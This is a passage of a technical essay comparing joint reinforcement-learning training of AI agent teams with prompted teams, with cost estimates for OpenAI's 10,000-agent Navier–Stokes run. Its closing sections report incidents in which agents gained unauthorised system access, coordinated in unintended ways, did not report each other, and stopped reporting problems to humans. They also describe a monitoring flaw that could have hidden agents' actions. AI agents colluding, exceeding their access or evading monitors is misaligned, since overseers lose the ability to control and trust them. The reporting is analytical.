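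The team leads best-of-four by 9.4 points, or 18 of the 192 test attempts, but the lead isn't statistically significant after correction for two comparisons. With six agents, the lead is 7.3 points and remains significant. Jha and colleagues therefore have reasonable evidence of a small advantage over best-of-N.

The team was already 3.1 points ahead after imitation, so only part of its lead comes from reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the team gained 4.7 points while the solo agents lost 1.6. Solo training raised the success rate of single attempts from 36% to 39%, but four copies together did no better. The copies may have become more alike, which would make extra ones less useful. A solo method that rewards varied searches might be a stronger competitor.

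Teams without messages did 19 points worse than s³, but that gap exaggerates the value of communication, because these teams also did 10 points worse than the solo-trained agents. They started from weights trained to imitate communicating explorers, and without messages they tended to choose the same first door. Late in training, they found the exit only about half the time when it was behind the third door. The solo-trained agents spread their first moves almost evenly across all three doors. The lead of s³ over the solo-trained agents is therefore a better estimate of what a developer gains from training a communicating team.

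Individual rewards worked as well as the shared reward here. Jha and colleagues explain that any agent can reach the exit, so reports from teammates help it earn its own reward. This explains why an agent would read messages, but not why it would keep sending them, since only the first agent to reach the exit is rewarded. Agents may have kept sending them because they had already learned from the demonstrations to announce their branches before training began, and 200 updates may have been too few to remove the habit.

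Without demonstrations, the team had no advantage. Its success rate rose from 2.6% to 13.5%, while best-of-four with solo training rose from 12.0% to 15.1%. Early in training, about 6% of teams succeeded. If attempts were independent, 63% of groups of eight teams would have contained only failures. For solo attempts, which had a 4.6% success rate, about 22% of groups of 32 would have contained only failures. The same number of agent runs therefore gave solo training more groups to learn from. Imitation raised both methods above this range of success rates, but it also supplied the search strategy and message format, which left less to learn through reinforcement learning.

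Agents in the maze teams still misled each other after training. In about a third of the teams' failures, an agent had read a false report that the branch containing the exit was empty. Teams with such a report succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 89% for the others. The shared reward reduced false reports only slightly over the run. LEAD-RL's judge is meant to catch this kind of error.

Team training also makes agents worse at working alone. A single agent from an s³ team had a maze solve rate 8.3 points lower than that of a solo-trained agent. A developer who wants one model for both team and solo work may have to include solo runs in training, as General Reasoning did with Avalon.

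### More agents than in training

If teams of four learn habits that also work in teams of sixteen, a developer can train small teams and deploy large ones. Training would then take a quarter as many agent runs for the same number of team attempts. Jha and colleagues tested this by running the trained models in teams of up to sixteen without further training.

| Agents | Pooling: lead over imitating successful teams | Maze: lead over solo-trained best-of-N |
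|---|---|---|
| 1 | n/a | −8.3 points |
| 2 | n/a | +4.7 |
| 4 (as in training) | +58.3 | +9.4 |
| 6 | +79.7 | +7.3 |
| 8 | +52.6 | +0.5 |
| 12 | +17.7 | −1.6 |
| 16 | all methods mostly fail | 0.0 |

In the pooling task, the lead is large but the success rate falls quickly, to about 55% with eight agents and 18% with twelve. Some decline is unavoidable because an agent that collects all N numbers needs N − 1 successful transfers, each of which includes sending, reading and recording a number. If each transfer succeeds with probability q, all of them succeed with probability q^(N − 1).

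A success rate of 93% with four agents corresponds to a q of about 97.7%. If q stayed the same, success would be about 85% with eight agents and 77% with twelve. The measured rates instead correspond to a q of roughly 92% with eight agents and 85% with twelve. These estimates are rough because they treat one agent as the collector. Individual transfers become less reliable as the team grows, possibly because agents must track more senders than in training and messages fill more of their context.

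In the maze, communicating teams lose their lead at sixteen agents because independent agents also find nearly every exit. The task therefore can't show whether communication would still help a large team on a harder problem. At smaller sizes, four communicating agents almost match six solo-trained ones, and six almost match eight, so communicating teams do nearly the same work with a quarter to a third fewer agents.

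Training small teams therefore looks like a sensible way to save money if the deployed team is somewhat larger, perhaps up to twice the size. The evidence doesn't support deploying much larger teams than that without more training. A developer could train mostly with small teams and add some larger ones near the end, but these experiments don't test that.

### One training run of each kind

Jha and colleagues trained each version only once. Their averages come from six seeds, all testing the same trained weights on the same 32 problems, so the reported errors don't measure how much a second training run might differ. This matters a lot for the 7- to 9-point leads in the maze, but hardly at all for the 58-point lead in pooling.

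The tasks are also far simpler than the work that developers want swarms to do. In the pooling task, agents must communicate because each sees only part of the problem, whereas a research or programming task can usually be given in full to one agent. The maze has an unmistakable exit and branches that are easy to divide up. The models are small too, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, compared with Avalon's 120 billion. The gains from prompting in ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a stronger model might need less training to communicate well.

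Jha and colleagues also did not test one agent with the whole team's token allowance. General Reasoning did, and that control recovered most of Avalon's gain. In the maze, one agent with 32,768 tokens could search many more rooms, though it would take longer than four agents working in parallel.

### A similar run for $50

The pooling experiment is cheap enough for a hobbyist to repeat. Hugging Face published an adaptation on November 26, 2026, with the same small model and teams of four. Its main run used eight H200 chips and 75 updates, according to 智东西's *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026), a Chinese news report on the project. The success rate rose from 6.6% in the first five updates to 82.3% in the last five, and the trained team solved 26 of 32 new problems. Tokens per attempt fell 37%, from about 12,800 to 8,000.

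The $50 recipe is smaller, with 50 updates of about 150 team attempts each. When the developers of TRL, Hugging Face's training library, ran it on two H100 chips, the team reached 60.9% on new problems. It had clearly learned to cooperate, but was less reliable than the team in the main run.

Hugging Face also compared one attempt by the trained team with eight attempts by the team at the start of training. The eight attempts solved 37.5% of problems and used about 103,000 tokens per problem, while the single trained attempt solved 82.3% with about 8,000. If attempts in the main run averaged 10,000 tokens, training generated about 190 million tokens. The trained team uses 95,000 fewer tokens per problem, so it would offset the tokens used in training after roughly 2,000 problems. For a job that a team does often, training can therefore reduce total token use, even if a prompted team would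 eventually succeed with repeated attempts.

Training teams on long tasks would cost much more. The $50 recipe involves about 7,500 team attempts of perhaps 10,000 tokens each. The earlier software-engineering example, with ten agents and 1.3 million tokens per attempt, would need 130 times as many tokens for the same number of attempts, or about $6,500 at the same price per token. A model with 12 billion active parameters, such as Avalon's, needs around 20 times as much compute per token as one with 0.6 billion, so using one would raise the total to about $130,000. Longer contexts and slow tools would add to that, and a harder task would probably need more attempts. The software for joint training is now available to anyone, but the cost of rollouts still limits who can train teams on long tasks.

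## Anthropic's Research system: the case for prompting a team instead of training it

A developer who can't afford long team rollouts can still build a team of agents by writing instructions for them. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, explains how the company did this for Research, a feature of its assistant Claude that searches the web and a user's documents. The system ran on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since surpassed, but the account still shows in detail what instructions can do.

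### A lead agent and its subagents

When a user asks a question, a lead agent plans the research and saves the plan outside its 200,000-token context window. It then starts subagents, usually three to five at once. Each searches in its own context window and reports back, and the lead agent decides whether to start more. Once the lead agent has enough material, another agent adds the citations. K2.5's swarm has almost the same layout, but Anthropic relied mainly on prompts to improve how its agents behaved.

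On Anthropic's internal research test, a team of Opus 4 with Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This is a relative gain, so if the single agent had scored 40%, the team would have scored 76%. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

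The team also used far more tokens. Multi-agent systems typically use nearly four times as many as single agents (about 15 times as many as a chat, compared with about 4 times). Anthropic doesn't mention letting the single agent use as many tokens as the team. In its analysis of BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from using more tokens. Much of Avalon's gain did, as General Reasoning found when it gave a single agent the team's token allowance.

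### Failures that better instructions fixed

Agents in early versions of the system started 50 subagents for simple questions, searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist and distracted each other with updates. The lead agent also wrote briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025.

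Anthropic rewrote the lead agent's instructions so that every brief had to include an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and the task's limits. It also added rules for how much effort to spend. A simple fact needs one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison might need two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research can use more than ten subagents. Moonshot trained K2.5's coordinator to make the same kind of decision. Writing rules costs much less than training, but the rules are cruder than what a coordinator could learn from thousands of attempts.

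Developers can also repair parts of a prompted system separately. Anthropic had an agent try out a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrite the tool's description, which cut the time later agents needed for their tasks by 40%. However, small changes to the lead agent could unpredictably change what the subagents did, so developers still have to test the whole team after each edit. Joint training makes repairs harder, because developers can't remove a bad habit from the weights by editing a prompt.

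Prompt edits need the least testing while the agents still make gross mistakes. Anthropic began with about 20 questions, since an early edit might raise the success rate from 30% to 80%. Smaller gains take many more questions to detect. If two prompts each succeed about 80% of the time, the difference between their scores on 20 questions has a standard error of 13 points. For a 5-point gain to be twice the standard error, each prompt needs about 500 questions, and every question takes a full team run.

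It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic now trains Claude to work in teams. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reported that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with clear inputs and outputs. They struggle when they are long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. The company called it crucial that agents learn to coordinate. Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) advised developers on when to use fewer subagents and how to move their work into the main agent's loop. A developer can undo a prompted team this way without wasting a training run.

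### What untrained coding teams achieve

Research is easy to divide, but in 2025 Anthropic considered most programming a poor fit for teams. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) tested how far untrained teams could get with programming. It used ProgramBench, which has 200 tasks. In each, agents get a program they can run but not read, along with its documentation, and have to write a new program that behaves the same way. Hidden tests score the new program from 0 to 1.

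A lead agent could delegate work to up to five workers, each of which saw only its own assignment and returned a final message. The models were Sol, Terra and Luna, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, of which Sol was the strongest and Luna the cheapest. Samway and colleagues gave the lead either minimal instructions, which let it decide when to delegate, or fuller ones, which required it to plan, write and verify the program and specified which of these stages it should use workers for. The table gives average scores over three runs for Sol alone and for all-Sol teams.

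| Set-up | Lead waits for workers | Lead keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, minimal instructions | 0.521 | n/a |
| One agent, fuller instructions | 0.577 | n/a |
| Team, minimal instructions | 0.618 | 0.559 |
| Team, workers used at every stage | 0.631 | 0.632 |
| Team, workers only help to plan | 0.634 | 0.636 |
| Team, workers only write code | 0.596 | 0.593 |
| Team, workers only verify | 0.600 | 0.591 |

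(For one agent, the first column simply gives its score.)

The best team scored 11.5 points more than one agent with minimal instructions, but giving the single agent fuller instructions produced about half that gain. Teams generally cost three to seven times as much as one agent. Under minimal and full guidance, they also took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long because they did much more work, making 44 to 140 tool calls per task compared with about 20 for one agent. Anthropic's parallel searches, by contrast, cut research time by up to 90%. Running agents in parallel saves time only if they mostly divide up work that one agent would have done anyway.

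Samway and colleagues didn't give the single agent and the team equal budgets, so a single agent with several times as much money to spend might have done as well as the team. Their results are therefore better evidence on how to organise a team than on whether to use one.

The cheapest good design had the workers explore the original program before the lead wrote any code. It scored as well as using workers at every stage and cost half as much. A weaker model could also do this planning work. A Sol lead with Luna planners achieved 47.5% of the gain from an all-Sol planning team for 13.9% of the extra cost. When Luna workers wrote code, the team scored lower than Sol alone. Adding Luna planners kept raising the score up to sixteen workers, the largest number tested, while adding coders or verifiers beyond four helped little.

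Reinforcement learning had similarly moved Avalon's software teams from dividing a program into components towards having one main builder with support. Samway and colleagues arrived at a related design by comparing a few sets of instructions. By experimenting, a developer can evidently find some of what teams learn through joint training and write it down in a paragraph. But the best design depends on the task. In Commit0-Lite, a set of 16 tasks that supply the file layout and function outlines, workers helped most when they wrote code.

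### Whether a better model makes team training obsolete

A prompted team can switch to a new model as soon as one comes out. In 2025, Anthropic gained more from upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 than from doubling the older model's token budget. A developer with a jointly trained team would have to repeat the training on the new model to keep the benefits of joint training.

Whether retraining a team for each new model saves tokens overall depends on how much work the team gets. Hugging Face's trained pooling team needed roughly 2,000 problems to save as many tokens as its training had used. A developer who changes models every three months would need about 22 such problems a day to break even before the next change. The training environments can be reused, so later runs should cost less than the first. A company that makes its own models can also add team tasks to the reinforcement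 learning it already does for each new model. The case for prompting is therefore strongest for developers who rent models and can't train them.

No published experiment seems to test directly whether a better base model erases the gains from joint training. That would require comparing a trained team on the old model with teams on the new model, both with and without the same training. The ProgramBench results offer indirect evidence:

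| Model | One agent, fuller instructions | Best team of the same model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | 0.471 | 0.545 | 0.074 |
| Sol | 0.577 | 0.636 | 0.059 |

A single Sol agent beat the best all-Terra team, so upgrading the model helped more than adding teammates. But Sol still gained almost as much from a team as Terra did. These teams were untrained, so these results may not hold for jointly trained teams.

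Better models do seem to already have some of the skills that training teaches. Ling-3-Flash needed training before it could benefit from subagents, whereas three larger models in the same harness could benefit without it. A new model probably makes it unnecessary to train for delegation in general, but is less likely to replace training in habits that suit one particular harness, since it has had no chance to learn them if it has never worked there.

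A developer who changes the model in a prompted team also has to test the instructions again, though this is still far less work than another training run. With minimal instructions, Sol leads delegated readily, but Claude Opus 4.7 leads almost never did, and Samway and colleagues found no gain from the team (0.001 ± 0.022). With fuller instructions, Opus teams gained 4 to 6 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 delegated readily, but all its teams scored the same as a single agent or lower, at about twice the cost.

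### Changing the team but not the weights

Developers can automatically rewrite agents' instructions without changing the weights. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes methods that search for better prompts, better connections between agents or a better choice of agents. In many of them, a language model reads the record of an attempt and analyzes what went wrong. The record can show why the attempt failed, while group-relative training uses only a score, so these methods may need far fewer attempts.

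In *Evolving Agent Teams*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) used this approach to write fast programs for graphics chips. In their main example, agents had to write part of the calculation that the language model DeepSeek-V3 performs when it generates text. A supervisor agent reviews each team's work, diagnoses why progress has stalled and designs the next team, including its roles, the order of work and how it keeps records. All the teams share a set of files, so each can build on earlier results.

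After three teams in a row failed at the same step, the supervisor gave that step to one agent, barred that agent from the main program, and had a second agent improve everything else. The first agent also failed, but the second raised the program's speed from 0.34 to 0.49 times that of an expert-written version. Later the supervisor noticed that three teams had ignored a good recommendation because it was in an earlier team's report and not in the shared notes, so it introduced a summary that every later team had to read.

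On equal token budgets, the evolving team reached 0.74 times the expert version's speed and a single agent reached 0.51, each in the better of two runs. With a larger budget and more than 100 team designs, the evolving team reached 1.21 times. It's less clear how much of this came from redesigning the team, because Cao and colleagues give two different figures for a team with four fixed roles, apparently from a single run. One is 0.31, much slower than a single agent, and the other is 0.55, slightly faster.

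The same supervisor instructions also worked with newer models on other tasks, including robot control, which supports the claim that prompted systems are easy to upgrade. But this kind of search improves one program at a time. The agents record much of what they learn in notes about that program, which are of little use for the next task.

In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) looked for strategies that carry over to new problems. A team of three models from different companies (o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3) worked on 15 competition mathematics problems. One of the three read the transcripts and proposed changes to the roles, the phases of discussion and what each model sees. It could make up to three proposals in each of six rounds per problem, so there were at most 270 strategies. A strategy that solved its own problem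 also had to pass a test on five others, which brought the maximum to about 1,600 team runs before the final selection. Training in the s³ maze experiment took 25,600 team runs.

The team kept up to ten strategies and used them unchanged on new problems. Pappu and colleagues trained a second team, also from three companies, the same way on 25 science questions.

| Method | Mathematics and physics (5 tests) | Knowledge and logic (3 tests) |
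|---|---|---|
| Best single member | 48.8% | 65.9% |
| One model playing every role, similar compute | 58.7% | 72.1% |
| Three copies of one model, same strategies | 56.0% | 70.9% |
| Mixed team | 66.7% | 72.8% |
| At least one candidate answer is right | 75.2% | 87.9% |

In mathematics and physics, the mixed team scored 8 points higher than a single model with similar compute. This is the best evidence for mixing models from different vendors. Joint training can't easily do this because developers don't have access to the weights of most commercial models. They could at most train their own model alongside frozen ones. The 10.7-point lead over three copies of o3-mini probably overstates the value of mixing, since some strategies were built around the tendencies of particular models. For example, one strategy had the other two models check DeepSeek's unusual derivations.

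In knowledge and logic, the team led a single model by only 0.7 points. It often produced a right answer but failed to choose it. Across all eight tests, the gains were largest where outside judges could best tell correct reasoning from incorrect. Pappu and colleagues deliberately chose older models that left room for improvement, and a current model might need much less help on the same tests.

These strategies take little compute to find but a lot to use, because the team runs every one of them on each new question before a judge picks an answer. Joint training takes a lot of compute at the start, but afterwards the team may need only one attempt per question.

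Optimising a team with fixed weights doesn't always help. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compared a team with a single agent, using a frozen 7-billion-parameter model and the same number of model calls for each. On 134 household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, improving the single agent's prompt raised its success rate by 9.7 points. The optimised team scored highest, at 76.9%, but its lead over the optimised single agent wasn't statistically significant. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, optimisation had no effect and the team tended to do worse.

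*Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (2026) reports a case in which using a team helped but optimising it did not. On GAIA, a team built from the stronger of two Gemma-4 models scored 58.3% before optimisation, against 44.2% for the model alone. After optimisation, the team scored between 50.0% and 59.2%, depending on how it was organised.

Fixed-weight methods are thus a serious alternative to joint training when the improvement can be put into words the model can follow. Neither Cao and colleagues nor Pappu and colleagues compared their method with joint training on the same task, so we don't know how much training would add beyond these methods.

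### Which failures need training

Some failures of prompted teams come from the harness, so training the models wouldn't remove them. In Anthropic's 2025 system, the lead agent had to wait for each set of subagents to finish. It couldn't steer them while they worked, and they couldn't coordinate with each other, because the harness gave them no channel for it.

Developers can also have the harness enforce good behaviour. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that each served a different user but shared a resource such as a budget. In all four simulated settings, the group did worse than a single agent serving everyone. In the setting where agents placed a group food order, blocking them from ordering until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than running the task again. Training might teach agents to read their messages first, but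 a rule in the software enforces this every time.

| Failure | What helped | Could training fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dozens of subagents for a simple question | Written rules for effort | Yes, if the reward falls with cost |
| Vague briefs that lead to duplicate searches | Required contents for each brief | Yes, training the coordinator may be enough |
| Lead finishes before its workers do | Instruction to collect every report | Yes, though the harness could also forbid it |
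| Agents act without reading their messages | Block in the harness | Probably, but less reliably |
| Lead can't reach subagents while they work | New software | No |
| Teams miss advice in old reports | Summary that every team must read | Only if the agents can find the reports |
| Workers rarely help each other | Nothing so far | Possibly |

The third failure explains the low score of 0.559 in the ProgramBench results. Leads that kept working instead of waiting for their workers often acted on partial results or ended the task too early. With instructions to collect every report, they scored as well as leads that waited.

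The last failure is the best candidate for joint training. When Samway and colleagues gave all agents a tool for messaging each other, 84% of the messages in Sol teams went to the lead. Workers sent each other less than one message per task, even when told to collaborate. Scores didn't change for Sol or Terra teams and fell by 4 to 7 points for Luna teams. Either the agents didn't know how to help each other, or the task gave them little reason to, since the lead could still keep track of the whole program. Agents did learn to share through a common reward in the s³ pooling task, which no agent could solve alone.

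Companies already supply the structure for agents to cooperate more closely. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes a command in Antigravity, its programming tool, that starts a team of named agents. They split a task, work in parallel and coordinate on a shared message board, and a verifier checks their work. The agents still have to judge what to post and when to act on a teammate's post. Avalon's harness also has a message board, and two models that hadn't been trained in that harness did worse with a team than alone.

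## OpenAI's ten-thousand-agent run and the limits on training at that scale

In September 2026, OpenAI used a team of about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The team was over 30 times the size of the largest swarm Kimi K2.6 allows and about 1,000 times the size of Avalon's largest teams. A developer could in principle train a team this large the way General Reasoning trained Avalon, by repeating the task and comparing the results, but the cost would be enormous.

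### How the run worked

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a fluid whose flow starts out smooth can speed up without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on it.

OpenAI began the work on September 1 with an internal model that was much more capable than GPT-6 Astra and still in training. The company divided the agents into groups and let them send messages within each group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, and others tried to disprove this. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave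 them this result to build on.

The successful group finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The agents together wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. If 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, each would have averaged 13 million tokens, or about 41 a second, and one message every 20 minutes. A single agent writing at that speed would need 100 years to write all 130 billion tokens.

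OpenAI's researchers also steered the run. They chose which problem to concentrate on, used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group, and passed those ideas on in new prompts. Partway through, they switched the agents to a newer version of the model. A training system would have to automate these decisions or do without them.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about the training

When OpenAI published the proof, it didn't explain how it had trained the agents to work together. The best public evidence comes from Patel's interview with Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI (*Noam Brown*, 2026).

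According to a Chinese version of the interview, 林's *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说* (2026), Brown said that OpenAI deliberately trains its agents to be highly cooperative, using environments where several work together. This partly answers a question Zhang's survey left open in May, when no public document showed whether OpenAI trained its agents to coordinate. Brown was explaining the behaviour of an earlier model, so the Navier–Stokes model may have been trained differently, though probably not very differently.

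The harness has little built-in structure. An agent can message another at any time, and the message goes straight into the recipient's context. In another Chinese version, 程's *OpenAI推理之父最新访谈！数学只是多智能体时代的开胃菜* (2026), Brown recalls two agents that had reached different answers. They compared their reasoning until one accepted its error and told the rest of the team. Some teams developed a hierarchy, including agents that acted like middle managers. Brown said OpenAI gives the model some guidance on sensible communication, and the model has also learned a lot about human organisations from text.

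OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many agents its training teams have, how long their tasks last or how much compute the training takes. It also hasn't disclosed whether agents share one score or whether each training update covers all of them. Brown's description fits joint training like that of s³, but it also fits a single agent learning alongside frozen copies of itself.

### What one comparison would cost

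If OpenAI trained the whole team with the method General Reasoning used for Avalon, which compares 16 attempts at each task, each comparison would require 16 runs of 130 billion tokens, or 2.08 trillion tokens in total. If each run either succeeds or fails, its result carries at most one bit of information, so the system would learn at most one bit per 130 billion tokens, and nothing if all 16 runs failed.

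Willison calculates that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million tokens. At that price, the Navier–Stokes run would have cost $6.5 million, which is consistent with the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI executives mentioned to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The 16 runs would cost $104 million. An update with 128 rollouts of this size, the number used in LEAD-RL, would cost about $830 million, and one with 14,400, as in Avalon's largest updates, would cost about $94 billion. OpenAI's own cost per token may be well below the public price, but training of this kind would be unaffordable even at a tenth of that price.

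The table compares the full run with smaller ones, assuming that every agent writes 41 tokens a second. Only the first row uses a token count that OpenAI published.

| Team attempt | Tokens per attempt | Tokens for 16 attempts | Cost of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 agents for 88 hours | 130 billion | 2.1 trillion | $104 million |
| 100 agents for 50 hours | 740 million | 12 billion | $590,000 |
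| 16 agents for one hour | 2.4 million | 38 million | $1,900 |

One comparison between full-size runs costs as much as about 55,000 comparisons between teams of 16 agents working for an hour.

Sixteen full-size runs would also take 59 days one after another, or need 160,000 agents if run at once. 许's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！* reports Brown's estimate that frontier models are released about two months apart. The model would therefore be nearly due for replacement after a single comparison.

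### What has to carry over from smaller runs

Developers can make training easier by using smaller teams, setting shorter tasks or giving partial scores. These methods help only if the agents' habits still work with much larger teams and tasks.

Agents in a large team need skills that a small team can do without, such as deciding whom to ask and whom to tell. In a team of four, every agent can read every message. If the Navier–Stokes agents had sent all 2.7 million of their messages to everyone, at 100 tokens per message, each agent would have had to read 270 million tokens, about 20 times as many as it wrote. The s³ teams already shared numbers less reliably at two or three times their training size, and going from 16 agents to 10,000 is a 625-fold increase.

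Long tasks also require agents to leave notes that are still useful days later and to abandon an approach after many hours of work. An hour of training gives them little practice at either. Bad habits can also go unnoticed in short tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that an internal model built to work alone for very long periods had shown unwanted behaviour that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access while it wrote new tests and strengthened the safeguards.

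Partial scores help only if they predict success on the whole task. A mathematics team could earn points for each intermediate result that passes a check in Lean, but it might then collect easy results that don't lead to the proof.

Short tasks also become less useful as models improve. Brown points out that a model learns nothing from a problem it can solve in a second. Programs such as AlphaZero avoided this by playing against themselves, so their opponent was always equally strong. Language model developers have to keep finding harder problems, which usually take longer and again make each rollout more expensive. Brown believes there are ways around this and that OpenAI hasn't reached the limit yet.

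The Navier–Stokes run is evidence that useful skills carry over. OpenAI started training the new model on August 28, about four days before the run began. The run itself lasted nearly that long, so this stage of training can't have included many attempts of the same length. Patel suggested that the model had learned from far easier problems with checkable answers, and Brown agreed. But nobody ran the same team with a model that had no practice in cooperating, so it isn't clear whether the transferred skill was mainly teamwork or mathematics.

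### Brown's estimate of 10%

Brown said he wouldn't attribute even 10% of the Navier–Stokes result to the use of many agents. He mainly credited a very strong general model that could work for a long time. He thinks extra agents allow more thinking in the same number of hours, but less efficiently than a single agent, because no agent has the whole context.

The estimate is a judgment, not a measurement. OpenAI has published tests of teams with up to about 16 agents. On some benchmarks, four agents took half as long as one and cost twice as much, and 16 followed a similar pattern but were slightly less efficient. Brown plans to look at teams of 64, 128 and 256, but says a full set of comparisons at 10,000 would be too expensive. He also doesn't know how long a single agent would have needed for Navier–Stokes.

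If speed kept doubling with every fourfold increase in agents, 10,000 agents would be 100 times as fast as one. A single agent would then have needed about a year, or less if the benefit of extra agents shrinks as teams grow, and would have used about 1% as many tokens. These estimates are a long extrapolation from 16 agents, and a single agent might have got stuck.

The team's share of the credit depends heavily on whether that year counts. We can calculate this share with the Shapley value, treating the strong model and the large team as the two parts and assuming that a large team using an older model would always fail. If the strong model alone would solve the problem 80% of the time given unlimited time, and would always solve it with the team, the team's share is ½ × (1 − 0.8) = 10%. If the deadline is 88 hours and the model alone would always miss it, the team's share is 50%.

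Brown's estimate is still a good reason to spend on the model first. A better model helps with every task, including those that one agent does alone. On ProgramBench, upgrading from Terra to Sol raised scores more than adding teammates did. The 10% also covers everything that many agents contributed, and a team that was only prompted would have contributed some of it, so the share due to team training must be smaller than 10%.

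Team training could still be a good use of the next dollar, even if it deserves only a small share of the credit. If it took 1% of a developer's budget and accounted for 3% of the result, it would be a good purchase. Nobody outside OpenAI can make this comparison for its team training, because the cost is unknown.

Small contributions from teammates can also decide whether a team solves the hardest problems. Suppose a proof has 50 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. The whole proof is right 8% of the time (0.95^50). If teammates catch four out of five mistakes, each step is right 99% of the time and the whole proof 61% of the time, even though the model still does nearly all the work. A better single model could achieve the same improvement, so this argument supports whichever option costs less. The case for team training is strongest when the model is already close to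 solving a problem, or when a deadline rules out waiting for one agent.

OpenAI is investing in both. It launched its personal agents, Dots, three weeks after the proof, and 林 reports that the company wants several of them to work together as a team in future.

### Pauses, monitoring and regulators

During OpenAI's training in 2026, agents coordinated in ways the company had not intended and gained unauthorised access to computer systems. This has delayed some training, including the large reinforcement learning runs that training big teams of agents together would require.

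After an incident in July, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks. Its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning runs were still on hold in mid-August, while smaller ones continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). After a separate incident in September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Training resumed on October 1 after OpenAI tightened security and barred internet access, Reuters reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic also paused some of its training, Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

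These pauses caused delays of only weeks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that neither company was stopping development. Ten days after announcing the first pause, OpenAI started training the model that solved Navier–Stokes.

The lasting changes may slow team training more. Without internet access, agents can still practise research on stored pages, as the Navier–Stokes agents did, but they can't practise using live services. Developers also have to move their work to more secure environments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many workloads stayed paused until developers had moved them.

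OpenAI has also extended its monitoring to cover more of its models' tool use. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it writes and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, and its teams should then pause the affected work if a serious violation is likely. In 30 minutes, 10,000 agents writing at the speed of the Navier–Stokes run produce about 740 million tokens.

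The run produced 2.7 million messages, too many for people to read themselves. Even at ten seconds per message, one person would need nearly four years of full-time work. Large teams therefore depend on automatic monitoring, which can also have gaps. METR and Redwood Research, two safety evaluators, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the flaws affecting its safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

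The European Commission may add legal delays. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies for information in October and is preparing formal investigations of both, which could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission has officially said only that it is assessing the companies' replies. Under the EU's AI Act, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

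The AI Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents that happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the Commission takes that view, developers may need to document the risks of a large training run before starting it, even if they don't plan to release the model.

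### Whether cooperative training was at fault

Brown blames the July incident on the model's values, not on the use of many agents. He argues that a model trained on a badly designed reward will pursue that reward in ways its developers didn't intend. He isn't surprised that no agent reported the others, because reporting would have earned no reward and interfered with earning one. General Reasoning gave much the same explanation when Avalon's agents stopped reporting problems to humans.

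But Brown also suspects that team training affected what the agents did. OpenAI was running them separately at the time, and according to 许, Brown thinks they cooperated anyway because every other agent they had met in training was a partner. This would help explain why the agents acted together, though bad values would still explain what they wanted to do.

*Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* suggests that cooperative training can teach agents to give up their own reward for the sake of the group. This would explain why some agents did things that lowered their own scores, which ordinary reward-seeking doesn't explain. It remains a hypothesis, but shared rewards do push agents toward such sacrifice, as the s³ pooling task showed.

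Brown defends cooperative training because he thinks the alternative is to train agents as opponents, which would teach them to deceive each other. He argues that if 1,000 agents all cooperate, developers have one system to align instead of 1,000. But cooperation also makes a failure worse, because agents that share a bad goal won't check each other. Brown says people at OpenAI still disagree about whether to train agents this way.

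## DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and forecasts of wider adoption

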